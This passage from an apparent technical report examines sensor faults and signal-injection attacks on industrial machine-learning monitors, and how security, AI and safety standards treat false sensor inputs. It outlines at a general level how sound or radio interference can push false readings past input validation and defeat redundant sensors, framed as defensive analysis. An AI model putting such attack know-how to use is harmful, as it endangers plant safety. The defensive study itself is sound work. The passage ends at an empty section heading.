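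Glare can saturate parts of a camera sensor, so that their values no longer represent the scene. In fog, the camera may measure the incoming light correctly, but that light contains too little information about the car ahead. A test of the camera's electronics would find no fault in fog, so the system also has to judge whether the image is good enough for driving. If its safe output is to hand control to the driver, it has to do so early enough for the driver to react.

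A second sensor based on a different physical principle might have helped. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla for material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but it does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver.

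The investigation moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes this as a required step before a possible recall and mentions six more crashes under review. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about the crashes and the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In its July letter, NHTSA still treats the failure as an alleged defect.

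Calculating a useful crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require the distance driven in each mode, which NHTSA has requested by month, and the share of that distance driven in poor visibility. Nine may also be an undercount, because limitations in Tesla's data made it hard to identify crashes consistently.

### How often sensors fail in service

Calculating a fault rate for industrial sensors requires a known number of sensors, a known period and a complete record of faults. The Buncefield investigation provides all three for a single gauge, which stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, or about once a week. Supervisors often cleared the fault by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck, and the depot's electronic defect log did not show it, so a fault rate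 calculated from that log would have been far too low.

Maintenance records at Texas City listed several work orders for the tower's high-level alarm as closed, but maintenance workers told the CSB that they had never completed the repairs. A count of closed orders would have made the alarm look better maintained than it was.

Both cases became public because of a disaster, so their sensors and maintenance were likely worse than usual. To estimate a representative rate of drift, stuck values or missing data, researchers would have to select sensors before knowing which ones would fail. They would also need to check the readings periodically against a reference, because a slowly drifting sensor may never trigger a repair request.

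Automatic checks can distort the record too. In 2017, the US climate agency NOAA discovered that its quality-control software had excluded correct readings from a temperature station in northern Alaska. The area had warmed so much that the software flagged the readings as instrument errors. If an operator counts every rejected reading as a sensor fault, such cases raise the apparent fault rate.

### Why attackers may prefer other routes

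In 2017, the US government's response team for industrial control systems issued an alert about design flaws in accelerometers. The alert shows that officials took the weakness seriously, but they were responding to laboratory experiments with sound by Trippel and colleagues, not to an incident in the field. One manufacturer then advised its customers to fasten circuit boards more firmly near the sensor, so that the boards would bend less and vibrate only at frequencies above the sensor's resonance. It also suggested cutting trenches around boards that carry loudspeakers, to reduce the vibration that reaches the sensor.

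Confirmed signal-injection attacks on industrial machine-learning models are hard to find. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many sensor attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and cite researchers who doubt that such attacks are practical or pose much of a threat to particular systems. Many of the experiments worked only at short range, and attackers often needed a copy of the target to prepare the signal.

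Intruders usually have easier options than injecting a signal into a sensor. Chigullapally and colleagues list default passwords, weak authentication and outdated firmware as common weaknesses in industrial systems. Plants often postpone updates because installing them means stopping production. An attacker who exploits such a weakness can work from another country and use the same method against many plants. Someone who injects a signal usually has to get close to one particular sensor, and cutting its cable may be simpler at that distance.

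Known attacks fit this explanation. The Triton malware targeted industrial safety systems through their software. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast without falsifying any sensor reading. Even Stuxnet's developers, who had considerable resources and wanted false readings, produced them in the controllers.

Apruzzese and colleagues document a similar gap between research and practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). Researchers often study calculated perturbations, while real attackers tend to evade machine-learning systems with simpler methods. The case studies concern online systems such as phishing detectors, so they are indirect evidence about industrial sensors.

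The sceptics have the better argument for an ordinary plant with poor network security. Buying special accelerometers would make little sense while the controller still has its default password. But their argument weakens as the plant improves its passwords, updates and network separation, because attackers then have fewer easy routes and manipulating a sensor becomes relatively more attractive.

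An attacker may not always need to be nearby. Trippel and colleagues controlled a phone's accelerometer with sound from a video played through the phone's own loudspeaker. An intruder could try something similar with any network-connected loudspeaker close to an industrial sensor.

### Why attacks may be missing from the records

An injected signal involves no unauthorised login, altered file or forged message, so searching the network logs would not reveal it. The plant may record the incident as a sensor fault or not record it at all. At Buncefield, neither the staff nor the maintenance contractor ever established why the gauge kept sticking. Nothing suggests an attack there, but if an attack had caused similar symptoms, they would probably not have identified it.

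Suppose an industry has 1,000 unexplained sensor faults a year and attackers cause ten of them. If investigators have enough evidence to recognise an attack in only one case out of 50, there is about a 36% chance that they will recognise none of the 50 attacks in five years. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that attacks do not happen.

However, the records are not evidence that attacks do happen, because they would look the same if there had been none. Attacks that cause serious damage are also less likely to stay hidden, because investigators examine the equipment closely, as the CSB did with the Texas City transmitter. Any missing cases are therefore more likely to be failed attempts or minor disruptions.

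Plant operators could learn more about what causes unexplained sensor faults by investigating a random sample of them. For each fault, they would need the raw signal from before and during it, a recording from a nearby antenna or microphone, and the original sensor for laboratory tests. If the sensor works normally in the laboratory and its replacement shows the same error in the plant, the cause is probably in the surroundings. The investigators would then have to trace the source and rule out ordinary interference.

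If 300 such investigations found no attack, attackers would probably account for less than 1% of unexplained faults in the participating plants (at 95% confidence). This assumes that the investigators would have recognised every attack. To test that assumption, a separate team could inject harmless signals into some of the sensors without telling the investigators. Comparing the risk of sensor attacks with that of network intrusions would also require counts of intrusions at the same plants over the same period. Legal duties to report incidents might help provide those counts.

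## What security standards and laws require of sensor inputs

Manufacturers have to pay for the checks that would protect the pump monitor, so many will add only those that a standard, a law or a customer requires. The main security standard for industrial components is IEC 62443-4-2. Three EU laws also apply to some of these components.

The current edition of IEC 62443-4-2 dates from 2019. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from the European electrotechnical standards body, would rewrite most of its requirements so that manufacturers can use the standard to show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. CENELEC's members could comment until 5 June 2026, and the German standards body DIN (2026) began its own project for the amendment in July. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019) lists the amendment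 as unpublished, with publication planned for August 2027, so the 2019 wording still applies and the draft may change.

### Input validation in IEC 62443-4-2

Requirement CR 3.5 covers input validation. In the 2019 edition, a component must validate the syntax, length and content of any data that it uses as an industrial process control input, or that arrives through an external interface and directly affects what the component does. The draft requirement no longer mentions process control inputs and covers input data that arrives through external interfaces and can affect the component's security.

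This deletion matters because a false vibration reading may leave the component's security intact. The pump monitor outputs the wrong label, but its firmware, keys and user accounts are unchanged. A manufacturer could argue that CR 3.5 doesn't apply to such a reading. The counter-argument is that CR 3.5 belongs to a group of requirements whose stated purpose includes protecting the component's internal operation from manipulation.

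The guidance in both versions mainly covers malformed data. CENELEC's examples include a misused decimal comma, text that a database executes as a command, and an input that overflows its memory buffer. The draft guidance recommends checking syntax, length and semantics (meaning), such as by looking for out-of-range values, invalid characters and incomplete data.

Suppose interference adds a false 100 Hz vibration of 0.4 g to the healthy motor's 0.3 g, and both are pure tones at different frequencies. The table shows whether the readings would pass checks of this kind.

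| Check | Rule in the pump monitor | Healthy motor | With the false vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | each sample is a signed 16-bit number | pass | pass |
| Length | a batch has 2,048 samples | pass | pass |
| Range | no sample exceeds 10 g | pass (peak 0.42 g) | pass (peak 0.99 g) |
| Meaning | the channel, unit and sampling rate are correct | pass | pass |

The false readings pass every check, but they raise the RMS from 0.3 to 0.5 g, the same value as for a worn bearing. Comparing them with a second sensor's readings could reveal the error, and this could also count as a check of meaning, but neither version of CR 3.5 requires it. The draft's acceptance criterion is that the component must be "resilient against invalid input data", and these readings are valid in form.

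The criterion is also the same at all four security levels. Level 1 is meant to reduce the risk of casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 the risk from highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. Other requirements in the draft become stricter as the level rises:

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication integrity (CR 3.1) | integrity checks on transmitted information | also verify the authenticity of received information | as level 2 | as level 2 |
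| Software and information integrity (CR 3.4) | integrity checks | also authenticity checks | also automatic notification of unauthorised changes | as level 3 |
| Input validation (CR 3.5) | resilience against invalid input | as level 1 | as level 1 | as level 1 |
| Predetermined outputs (CR 3.6) | deterministic behaviour of each output | as level 1 | as level 1 | as level 1 |
| Physical tampering (CR 3.11) | no requirement | resistance and detection | also automatic notification | as level 3 |

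A manufacturer could therefore sell a level 4 component that rejects skilfully forged network messages but accepts false readings caused by a cheap loudspeaker. The tampering requirement does not prevent this, because it concerns physical access to the inside of the component, and sound and radio waves can reach a sensor without anyone opening the housing.

### Is an analogue terminal an external interface?

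CR 3.5 applies only to external interfaces, which the draft defines as physical or logical interfaces that can be accessed from outside the component. Its examples are machine, network and user interfaces, and APIs. The definition seems to include the screw terminals that connect an analogue accelerometer to a controller, because they are physical and anyone standing in front of the controller can reach them. The guidance also mentions validation at driver level, and the software that reads the controller's analogue-to-digital converter is a driver.

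On the other hand, the draft's list of recommended evidence for CR 3.5 refers to protocols, data types and file formats, and an analogue voltage has no protocol or file format. Treating the terminal as an external interface could also bring in other requirements, such as CR 1.2, which from level 2 requires a component to identify and authenticate the other components it communicates with. An analogue accelerometer cannot present a certificate or password, but the draft guidance accepts physical location as a means of authentication, so a fixed cable from a known sensor to a known terminal might be enough.

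The literal definition favours counting the terminal, but evaluators may still concentrate on network traffic. For example, the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that maintains Linux for industrial devices, lists CR 3.5 as met after an outside tester fuzzed four network protocols by sending them many malformed inputs. That is reasonable evidence for an operating system's network functions, but it would be poor evidence for a finished device with an accelerometer because the test never exercised a sensor input.

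If the accelerometer sits in the same housing as the electronics, there may be no terminal, and the sensor input could then fall outside CR 3.5. The same sensor on an external cable would fall within it, although sound could mislead the accelerometer in either position.

### Corrupted signals and predetermined outputs

CR 3.1, on communication integrity, relates more directly to sensor readings. The draft guidance includes an example of an integrity violation in which measurement values change unintentionally between a sensor and a receiver. It also mentions electromagnetic interference, temperature and vibration, and recommends shielded cables and connectors.

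The pump monitor cannot sign the accelerometer's voltage, but the guidance allows other protective measures or explicit acceptance of the risk when a requirement is impractical to meet. Even perfect cable shielding would not protect against sound.

In the draft, CR 3.6 requires a component connected to an automation and control process to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The options include switching an output off, holding the last known good value and using a fixed value.

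If the pump monitor holds the last good value, it could report "healthy" while a bearing fails. A fixed label such as "no valid measurement" would be a better safe output.

The 2019 version of CR 3.6 applies whenever the component cannot maintain normal operation, whatever the cause, but the draft limits the requirement to attacks. The restriction is awkward for sensor inputs because a component often cannot tell an attack from a fault. A designer who wants the safe output to work during attacks would have to trigger it for unexplained faults too.

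Both versions also depend on the component detecting that something is wrong. A monitor that accepts the false 100 Hz vibration as real will keep producing labels as usual and will not switch to its safe output. CR 3.7 requires components to identify and handle error conditions, which might include a stuck or disconnected sensor. But its guidance covers only error messages that could help an attacker, such as one revealing that a user name does not exist.

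### Moving a duty from the component to the system

Under the draft, a component can rely on a supporting measure for requirements it does not meet on its own. A supporting measure is a function or procedure that the component's intended surroundings provide, and the manufacturer has to describe it in the component's documentation.

For example, the pump monitor's manual could require a shielded cable in a locked duct and a check of the vibration reading against the motor current. The manufacturer would have to document these measures, the integrator would have to install the cable and program the check, and the operator would have to keep both working. If nobody programs the check, the plant lacks a protection that the component's compliance depends on, even though the component hasn't changed.

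This division of labour often makes sense. The plant's controller has information that a pump monitor lacks, such as whether the operator has just opened a valve. The system is also the natural place to compare sensors from different manufacturers.

Duties can get lost when they pass through several companies, though. A separate table in the project's documentation leaves both validation of process control inputs and predetermined outputs to CIP's users. Those users are mostly device manufacturers, who may in turn pass these duties to the integrator. An operator would have to read several manuals to find out who checks the accelerometer, and might find that each company has left it to another.

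### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds manufacturers of products with digital elements that connect to a device or network. It therefore covers the pump monitor, which sends its labels over the plant network. It probably does not cover a purely analogue accelerometer sold separately, because the Act defines hardware as equipment that can process, store or transmit digital data.

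exida's *The CRA Timeline* (2026), a chart from a certification company, gives 11 September 2026 as the start of vulnerability reporting and 11 December 2027 as the start of enforcement. Products that manufacturers place on the market before the later date have to meet the design requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty includes these older products.

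The Act's main integrity duty, in Annex I, Part I, point 2(f), requires a product to protect stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data, as well as commands, programs and configuration, against manipulation that the user has not authorised, and to report corruption. Whether this covers signal injection depends on what counts as data. An attacker who changes the voltage before the converter digitises it has changed no stored or transmitted number, and the processor handles the resulting number correctly. But the attacker has manipulated the measurement without the user's permission, which is presumably the kind of harm the duty is meant to prevent.

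The draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-2 supports the narrower interpretation. Its annexes map most of its requirements to points in the Cyber Resilience Act. They map communication integrity to point (f), but they map input validation (CR 3.5) only to points (h), (i) and (j), which concern the availability of the product and of other services, and the limitation of attack surfaces. The threats listed under point (f) are tampering with data in storage, in transit or during internal processing, and tampering that goes undetected. The list, which is still a draft, does not include false physical signals.

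Once the EU cites the amended standard in its Official Journal, a product that meets the relevant clauses will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the Act. Manufacturers can also show compliance by other means, but using the standard would make it easier. Publication in August 2027 would leave them about four months before enforcement begins, and the citation could come after publication.

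Besides its specific duties, the Act requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks based on the product's intended use and operating environment, and to provide an appropriate level of protection. This general duty is a better basis than point (f) for demanding protection against signal injection because it does not depend on the definition of data, but it gives manufacturers a lot of discretion.

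The reporting duty is unlikely to produce good counts of sensor attacks soon. Manufacturers have to report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. An accelerometer's sensitivity to sound could qualify as a vulnerability, but an attack that looks like a sensor fault leaves little such evidence.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with false inputs much more directly. It applies to high-risk AI systems and binds their providers, usually the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in them or their environment. It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a possible solution. A drifting accelerometer would be a fault, and a second sensor would be a form of redundancy.

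Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. An injected signal that makes a worn bearing look healthy fits the latter description well, whether or not the attacker calculated it using a gradient.

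Most pump monitors will not be high-risk systems under the Act. A monitor that only helps technicians schedule maintenance is unlikely to qualify, but one that protects a public water supply by shutting down a failing pump might, because Annex III includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention systems for monitoring water pressure as a possible example.

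An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws that require an outside assessment. The 2024 Act listed laws on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among others. A monitor that prevents a pump from igniting fuel vapour might therefore qualify.

The EU postponed these duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force three days later. The rules for the uses in Annex III, including the water supply, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

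The delay was partly due to missing standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for deciding how much sensor error a model must tolerate. A provider and a regulator could easily disagree about what "as resilient as possible" means for a device with 8 KiB of memory.

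### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and binds manufacturers of machines and of separately sold safety components. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires them to adequately protect software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements against both accidental and intentional corruption. Covering both suits sensor inputs because the two can look identical in the readings.

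Section 1.1.9 also requires protection for hardware that transmits signals or data, but only if the hardware is relevant for connection or access to safety-critical software. This could include an accelerometer that feeds an emergency shutdown, or it could mean only network ports and similar access points.

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, is less ambiguous. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, a control system must withstand intended and unintended external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to a hazardous situation. Sound and radio interference are external influences in the ordinary sense, so the argument would be about whether an attack is reasonably foreseeable. A manufacturer could point to the lack of confirmed attacks in the field, while a regulator could reply that researchers have published such attacks for more than a decade and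 that the US government issued an alert about accelerometers in 2017.

The regulation covers the pump monitor if it is a safety component, for example if it stops the pump before a broken part can injure someone. A manufacturer that builds the monitor into its machine's control system has to account for it. A separate monitor that only reports bearing wear would probably not be covered.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amending act, explains that in 2026 the EU moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's product list, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The European Commission must instead add the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including those of Article 15, to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

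The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the effect will depend on the precise content of the delegated acts. Until they exist, machine manufacturers may rely on relevant standards under the AI Act, but hardly any are available yet. From January 2027, a manufacturer of AI-controlled machinery will therefore have to protect against corruption and foreseeable attacks without a binding rule that specifically mentions adversarial inputs.

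For other regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to limit overlaps with the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, adds that a high-risk AI system does not by itself require an outside assessment if the product law lets the manufacturer use harmonised standards instead.

The table summarises the position for the pump monitor.

| Text | Who must comply | Does it cover the pump monitor? | Main date |
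|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-2 | manufacturers that choose it or agree to it in a contract | yes, if the manufacturer claims compliance | 2019 edition in use |
| Cyber Resilience Act | mainly manufacturers | yes, because it connects to a network | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex III uses | mainly providers | only as a safety component, for example in a water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, regulated products | mainly providers | only if it is high-risk under a listed product law | 2 August 2028 |
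| Machinery Regulation | manufacturers of machines and safety components | if it performs a safety function or belongs to a machine's control system | 20 January 2027 |

### Voluntary guidance

Some voluntary guidance is clearer about false inputs than the binding texts. In 2025, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI. They require developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. "Unexpected inputs" would include many sensor faults not caused by an attacker. But the requirements set no limit on sensor error and bind a manufacturer only if a contract or another rule refers to them.

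The principles that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 are mainly for operators of critical infrastructure. Their advice to log a model's inputs and compare its outputs with readings from other sensors is useful, but it leaves much of the work to the operator, who can log the inputs only if the manufacturer has made them available.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks contains no requirements for products. A manufacturer could still use it as a checklist when assessing risks and add a second part for faults that involve no attacker.

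### Do the existing clauses already cover false readings?

Some engineers already interpret input validation broadly. MITRE ATT&CK's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023), part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, recommends checking that values are within their intended operating ranges. If a value is invalid, the controller should use a safe value or enter a safe state, and raise an alert or log the event. MITRE links this advice to CR 3.5 and CR 3.6. Instrumentation Tools reproduces a coding practice for industrial controllers that goes further by adding alerts for frozen values and for deviations that could indicate a replay attack. It links the practice to SR 3.5, the input-validation requirement for whole systems.

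On this interpretation, no new clause is needed. The companion standard on secure development, IEC 62443-4-1, requires manufacturers to draw up a threat model that covers external physical ports and, where applicable, attacks on hardware. A careful manufacturer should notice that sound or radio waves could mislead the accelerometer, and choose a countermeasure that suits the product. The risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should lead to the same result. Detailed rules could do harm, because no single set of checks suits every signal.

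The argument for an explicit requirement is that without one, a manufacturer can miss the problem and still comply. Suppose two companies make the same pump monitor. One identifies signal injection as a risk and adds a second sensor. The other considers it improbable, citing the lack of known attacks, and adds nothing. Both could satisfy the draft's criterion for CR 3.5 with the same network test and claim security level 4 for this requirement, so a customer comparing their certificates would see no difference.

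The clauses therefore allow the broad interpretation, but they do not reliably make manufacturers act on it. The draft would worsen this problem by removing process control inputs from CR 3.5 and limiting the requirement for predetermined outputs to attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses both faults and adversarial inputs explicitly enough, but it does not apply to most industrial monitors.

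An explicit requirement could have the manufacturer state, for each sensor input, the largest error and delay that the component tolerates, the physical signals it is built to withstand, and its output when it detects a violation. This would avoid prescribing the same checks for every sensor. Article 15 already requires providers to make a similar declaration about accuracy in the instructions for use. It may also be possible to add such a clause to the international 62443 series, which an IEC committee is revising to cover industrial internet of things devices explicitly. IEC (2025) released interim guidance on applying the series to these devices in December 2025.

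## What instrument, safety and electromagnetic standards require of sensor inputs

Many instrument and safety engineers would question whether sensor inputs need a new security clause. Plants dealt with broken wires, drifting gauges and radio interference long before anyone attacked a neural network, and many of the resulting controls work whatever the cause. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure whether the pressure transmitter has drifted or an attacker has falsified its reading. Buncefield and Texas City fit this view, because both sites had a separate high-level switch or alarm that could have worked if people had installed and maintained it properly. The Buncefield switch was missing a padlock, which a security clause would not have corrected.

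This argument is strong for sensor faults but weaker against an attacker who chooses a reading that looks normal, because most of the established controls were designed for accidental failures.

### How instruments report their own condition

Many industrial sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). For a thermometer that measures from 0 to 100 degrees, the conversion is

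temperature = 100 × (current − 4) / 16

so 12 mA means 50 degrees. A broken wire carries no current, and the controller cannot confuse this with 0 degrees, which would be 4 mA.

NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, extended this idea in its recommendation NE 43, which reserves certain currents for a transmitter to signal that it has detected its own failure. Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* gives the limits from the 2003 edition. The last column shows the temperature the thermometer would seem to report if software ignored these limits.

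| Current | Meaning under NE 43 | Apparent temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mA or less | failure | −2.5 °C or lower |
| between 3.8 and 20.5 mA | measurement | −1.3 to 103.1 °C |
| 21 mA or more | failure | 106.3 °C or higher |

Preprocessing can easily destroy information about sensor faults. If it clips every value to the range from 0 to 100 degrees, a failure signal of 21 mA becomes a reading of 100 degrees and a broken wire becomes 0 degrees. A model would process both as ordinary temperatures. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the newer edition adds a safety margin for signal detection in control systems and covers how devices behave during startup.

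A single current can indicate a failure but not its cause. A further recommendation, NE 107, therefore defines four status categories, which the instrument manufacturer Endress+Hauser (2026) describes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Status | Meaning | Example in the pump monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | a malfunction has made the signal invalid | the accelerometer fails its self-test |
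| Check function | the signal is temporarily invalid | a technician is calibrating the sensor |
| Out of specification | the device is operating outside its permitted limits | the housing is too hot for the accelerometer |
| Maintenance required | the signal is valid, but the device will soon need attention | deposits are building up on the sensor mount |

NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised* explains that the 2017 edition also lists malfunctions that manufacturers can adopt as goals for self-diagnosis. Endress+Hauser notes that many devices still send analogue signals, which limit how much diagnostic detail reaches the plant.

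### What a model loses when the quality flag disappears

OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data, attaches a 32-bit status code to each value. Two of the bits classify the value as good, uncertain or bad. OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires receiving programs to check the code every time, to use uncertain values with care and never to use bad ones. OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* adds codes for sensor data that give reasons such as a sensor failure, a calibration fault or a value calculated from too few good sources.

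Suppose the link to an oil thermometer fails at 60 degrees while the oil keeps heating up. The server can keep delivering 60 with a status code that marks it as uncertain and as the last usable value. If preprocessing stores only times and values, the model receives a constant 60, just as it would if the oil temperature were stable. Windmann and colleagues suspected that this ambiguity explained the forecasting model Chronos-2's poor results with stuck sensors. When the device or server detects the failure, passing a flag to the model removes the ambiguity. A one-bit flag for each of 96 hourly readings on the 12 channels of SensorFault-Bench's Beijing data would take up only 144 bytes.

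An OPC UA server has to return an empty value when the status is bad. If preprocessing replaces that empty value with zero, the oil temperature appears to be zero degrees.

Averages make the loss even harder to see. Cognite's *Status codes*, the documentation of an industrial data platform, gives an example with five readings, in which 1, 2 and 3 are good, 4 is uncertain and 5 is bad.

| Readings in the average | Result |
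|---|---|
| good only | 2.0 |
| good and uncertain | 2.5 |
| all five, without flags | 3.0 |

The platform excludes uncertain and bad readings by default, but treats a reading without a status as good. If someone exports the five values without their status codes and imports them again, the platform treats all five as good. A model trained on data with the same mistake would learn to treat readings from failed sensors as part of normal operation.

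Even a complete set of flags has to be read carefully. OPC UA still classes a value as good when a person has typed it in to replace the measurement, and gives the reason only in the more detailed code. It also has no code for a value that is merely old, so the receiving program has to check the timestamp.

The bigger limitation is that a device can flag only the problems it detects. On a 4–20 mA loop, the false level of 78% at Texas City would have corresponded to a current of about 16.5 mA, well within the range for valid measurements. The transmitter was working, so it had no failure to report. An injected signal that stays within the normal range would also arrive with the status "good".

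### Scoring the quality of sensor data

A plant can also assess a whole set of readings after collecting them. ISO 8000-210 (ISO, 2024) defines five quality characteristics for digital sensor data and gives a ratio for measuring each. The table applies them to a batch of pump-monitor readings in which interference has added a false 100 Hz vibration with an RMS of 0.4 g. The limits are illustrative.

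| Characteristic | Share of samples that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | within 0.05 g of the true value | about 6% |
| Completeness | received, out of 2,048 expected | 100% |
| Consistency | within the rule, here a limit of 10 g | 100% |
| Precision | recorded with the required 16 bits | 100% |
| Timeliness | time-stamped within the permitted delay | 100% |

Only the accuracy score reveals the false vibration, and the monitor cannot calculate that score without the true acceleration. Consistency is more useful in practice because ISO 8000-210 allows rules that relate several sensors. A rule requiring two different vibration sensors to agree could expose the error.

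The standard's scope excludes analogue data and its conversion to digital form, where most signal injection takes effect. Its list of causes covers sensor faults, software errors, poor field conditions and hardware or network failures, but not attacks. Its vocabulary is still useful. The final draft, ISO's *Data quality* (2024), names 15 types of anomaly in single sensors, such as drift, stuck values and latency, and three that appear only when several sensors are compared. The companion standard ISO 8000-220, ISO's *Data quality* (2025), adds measures for data quality characteristics and these anomalies.

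### Functional safety and the assumption of random faults

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electronic protective systems. Their safety functions bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, for example by stopping a pump before a failing bearing ignites fuel vapour.

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A resistor wearing out is a random failure because nobody can predict when it will happen. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or how the equipment is used. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains that systematic failures received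 more attention as software took over safety functions.

For random failures, engineers calculate how many dangerous ones the device's own tests will find. This share is the diagnostic coverage:

DC = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

A sensor input might have 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours: 600 from broken wires, 300 from stuck values and 100 from slow losses of sensitivity. If the tests find every broken wire and stuck value but miss the losses of sensitivity, the coverage is 900/1,000 = 90%, and 100 dangerous failures per billion hours remain undetected. Across 10,000 such devices, about nine dangerous failures a year would go undetected.

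An undetected failure lasts until the next inspection. With an undetected failure rate λ and a time T between inspections, the sensor is in this condition for an average share of time of about

λT/2

With yearly inspections, this is one hour in 2,300. Redundancy improves the figure enormously. If either of two independent sensors can stop the pump, both have failed at once for a share of about

(λT)²/3

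or one hour in 3.9 million. Safety engineers know that failures are rarely so independent, and IEC 61508 makes them allow for common causes. If 5% of the undetected failures affect both sensors, the result worsens to about one hour in 45,000, and common causes account for almost all of it.

An attacker invalidates each step of this calculation. The 90% coverage reflects how often the three faults occur naturally, but an attacker can imitate a loss of sensitivity every time, and the tests will then detect no attacks. If the two accelerometers are of the same type, one sound may disturb both, so the share of failures with a common cause rises from 5% to 100% and the second sensor adds nothing. The attacker can also wait for the hour in which a false reading does the most harm.

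An accelerometer's sensitivity to sound is closer to a systematic failure than to a random hardware failure. Paired chips behaved identically in experiments by Trippel and colleagues, which suggests that every unit of the model has this sensitivity. Only a design change removes it. IEC 61508 therefore gives a careful engineer good reasons to use sensors that work on different physical principles. It also recommends a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis finds malicious action reasonably foreseeable. This is the strongest part of the engineers' case, but it depends on somebody considering signal injection foreseeable.

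### Learned models in safety functions

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover the use of AI, and some forbid it. In the technical report's example classification scheme, Class I technology can meet the existing standards, Class II technology needs additional methods, and Class III technology has no known methods that would reduce the risk enough. The code library that runs a neural network may belong to Class I, while a deep-learning model more likely belongs to Class II or III.

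Classification under the scheme also depends on what the model does. If the pump monitor could stop the pump on its own as part of a safety function, it would fall into the most critical usage level. If it only helped technicians plan maintenance and could not affect a safety function, it would fall into the least critical. The scheme allows learning during operation only at this lowest level. A safety device therefore could not keep adapting to a bearing's vibration on site. This restriction would also prevent false readings from becoming training data.

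TR 5469 separates malicious inputs that break the software, such as one that overflows a memory buffer, from those that make a model give a wrong answer while the software runs normally. It leaves the first kind to existing security standards, including the IEC 62443 series. For the second kind, it says the existing standards for non-AI systems are insufficient. This applies to the pump monitor, because TR 5469 adds that a local model connected straight to its sensors is still open to physical attack.

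TR 5469 recommends assessing how such an attack would affect safety before choosing countermeasures, and taking the sensor and preprocessing into account. It also describes a supervision function that takes over when it detects a problem. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports a simulated trial of this approach. In 10,000 scenarios, a learned controller with protective checks around it moved a robot arm while a worker entered its workspace in different ways. Each check made the robot safer, and using all of them worked best, but they sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished the task safely.

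The trial is good evidence that ordinary software can limit the effects of a learned controller's mistakes. It is weaker evidence of protection against false readings, because a supervisor that uses the same falsified sensor may make the same mistake as the model. The supervisor would need a source of information that the attacker does not control.

A technical report contains no binding requirements, but its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain some. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, on requirements, as a project that began in February 2025, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI says the content includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. These may lead a designer to think about signal injection, but they set no limit on the sensor error that a model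 must tolerate. Part 3, with examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

### What an electromagnetic immunity test shows

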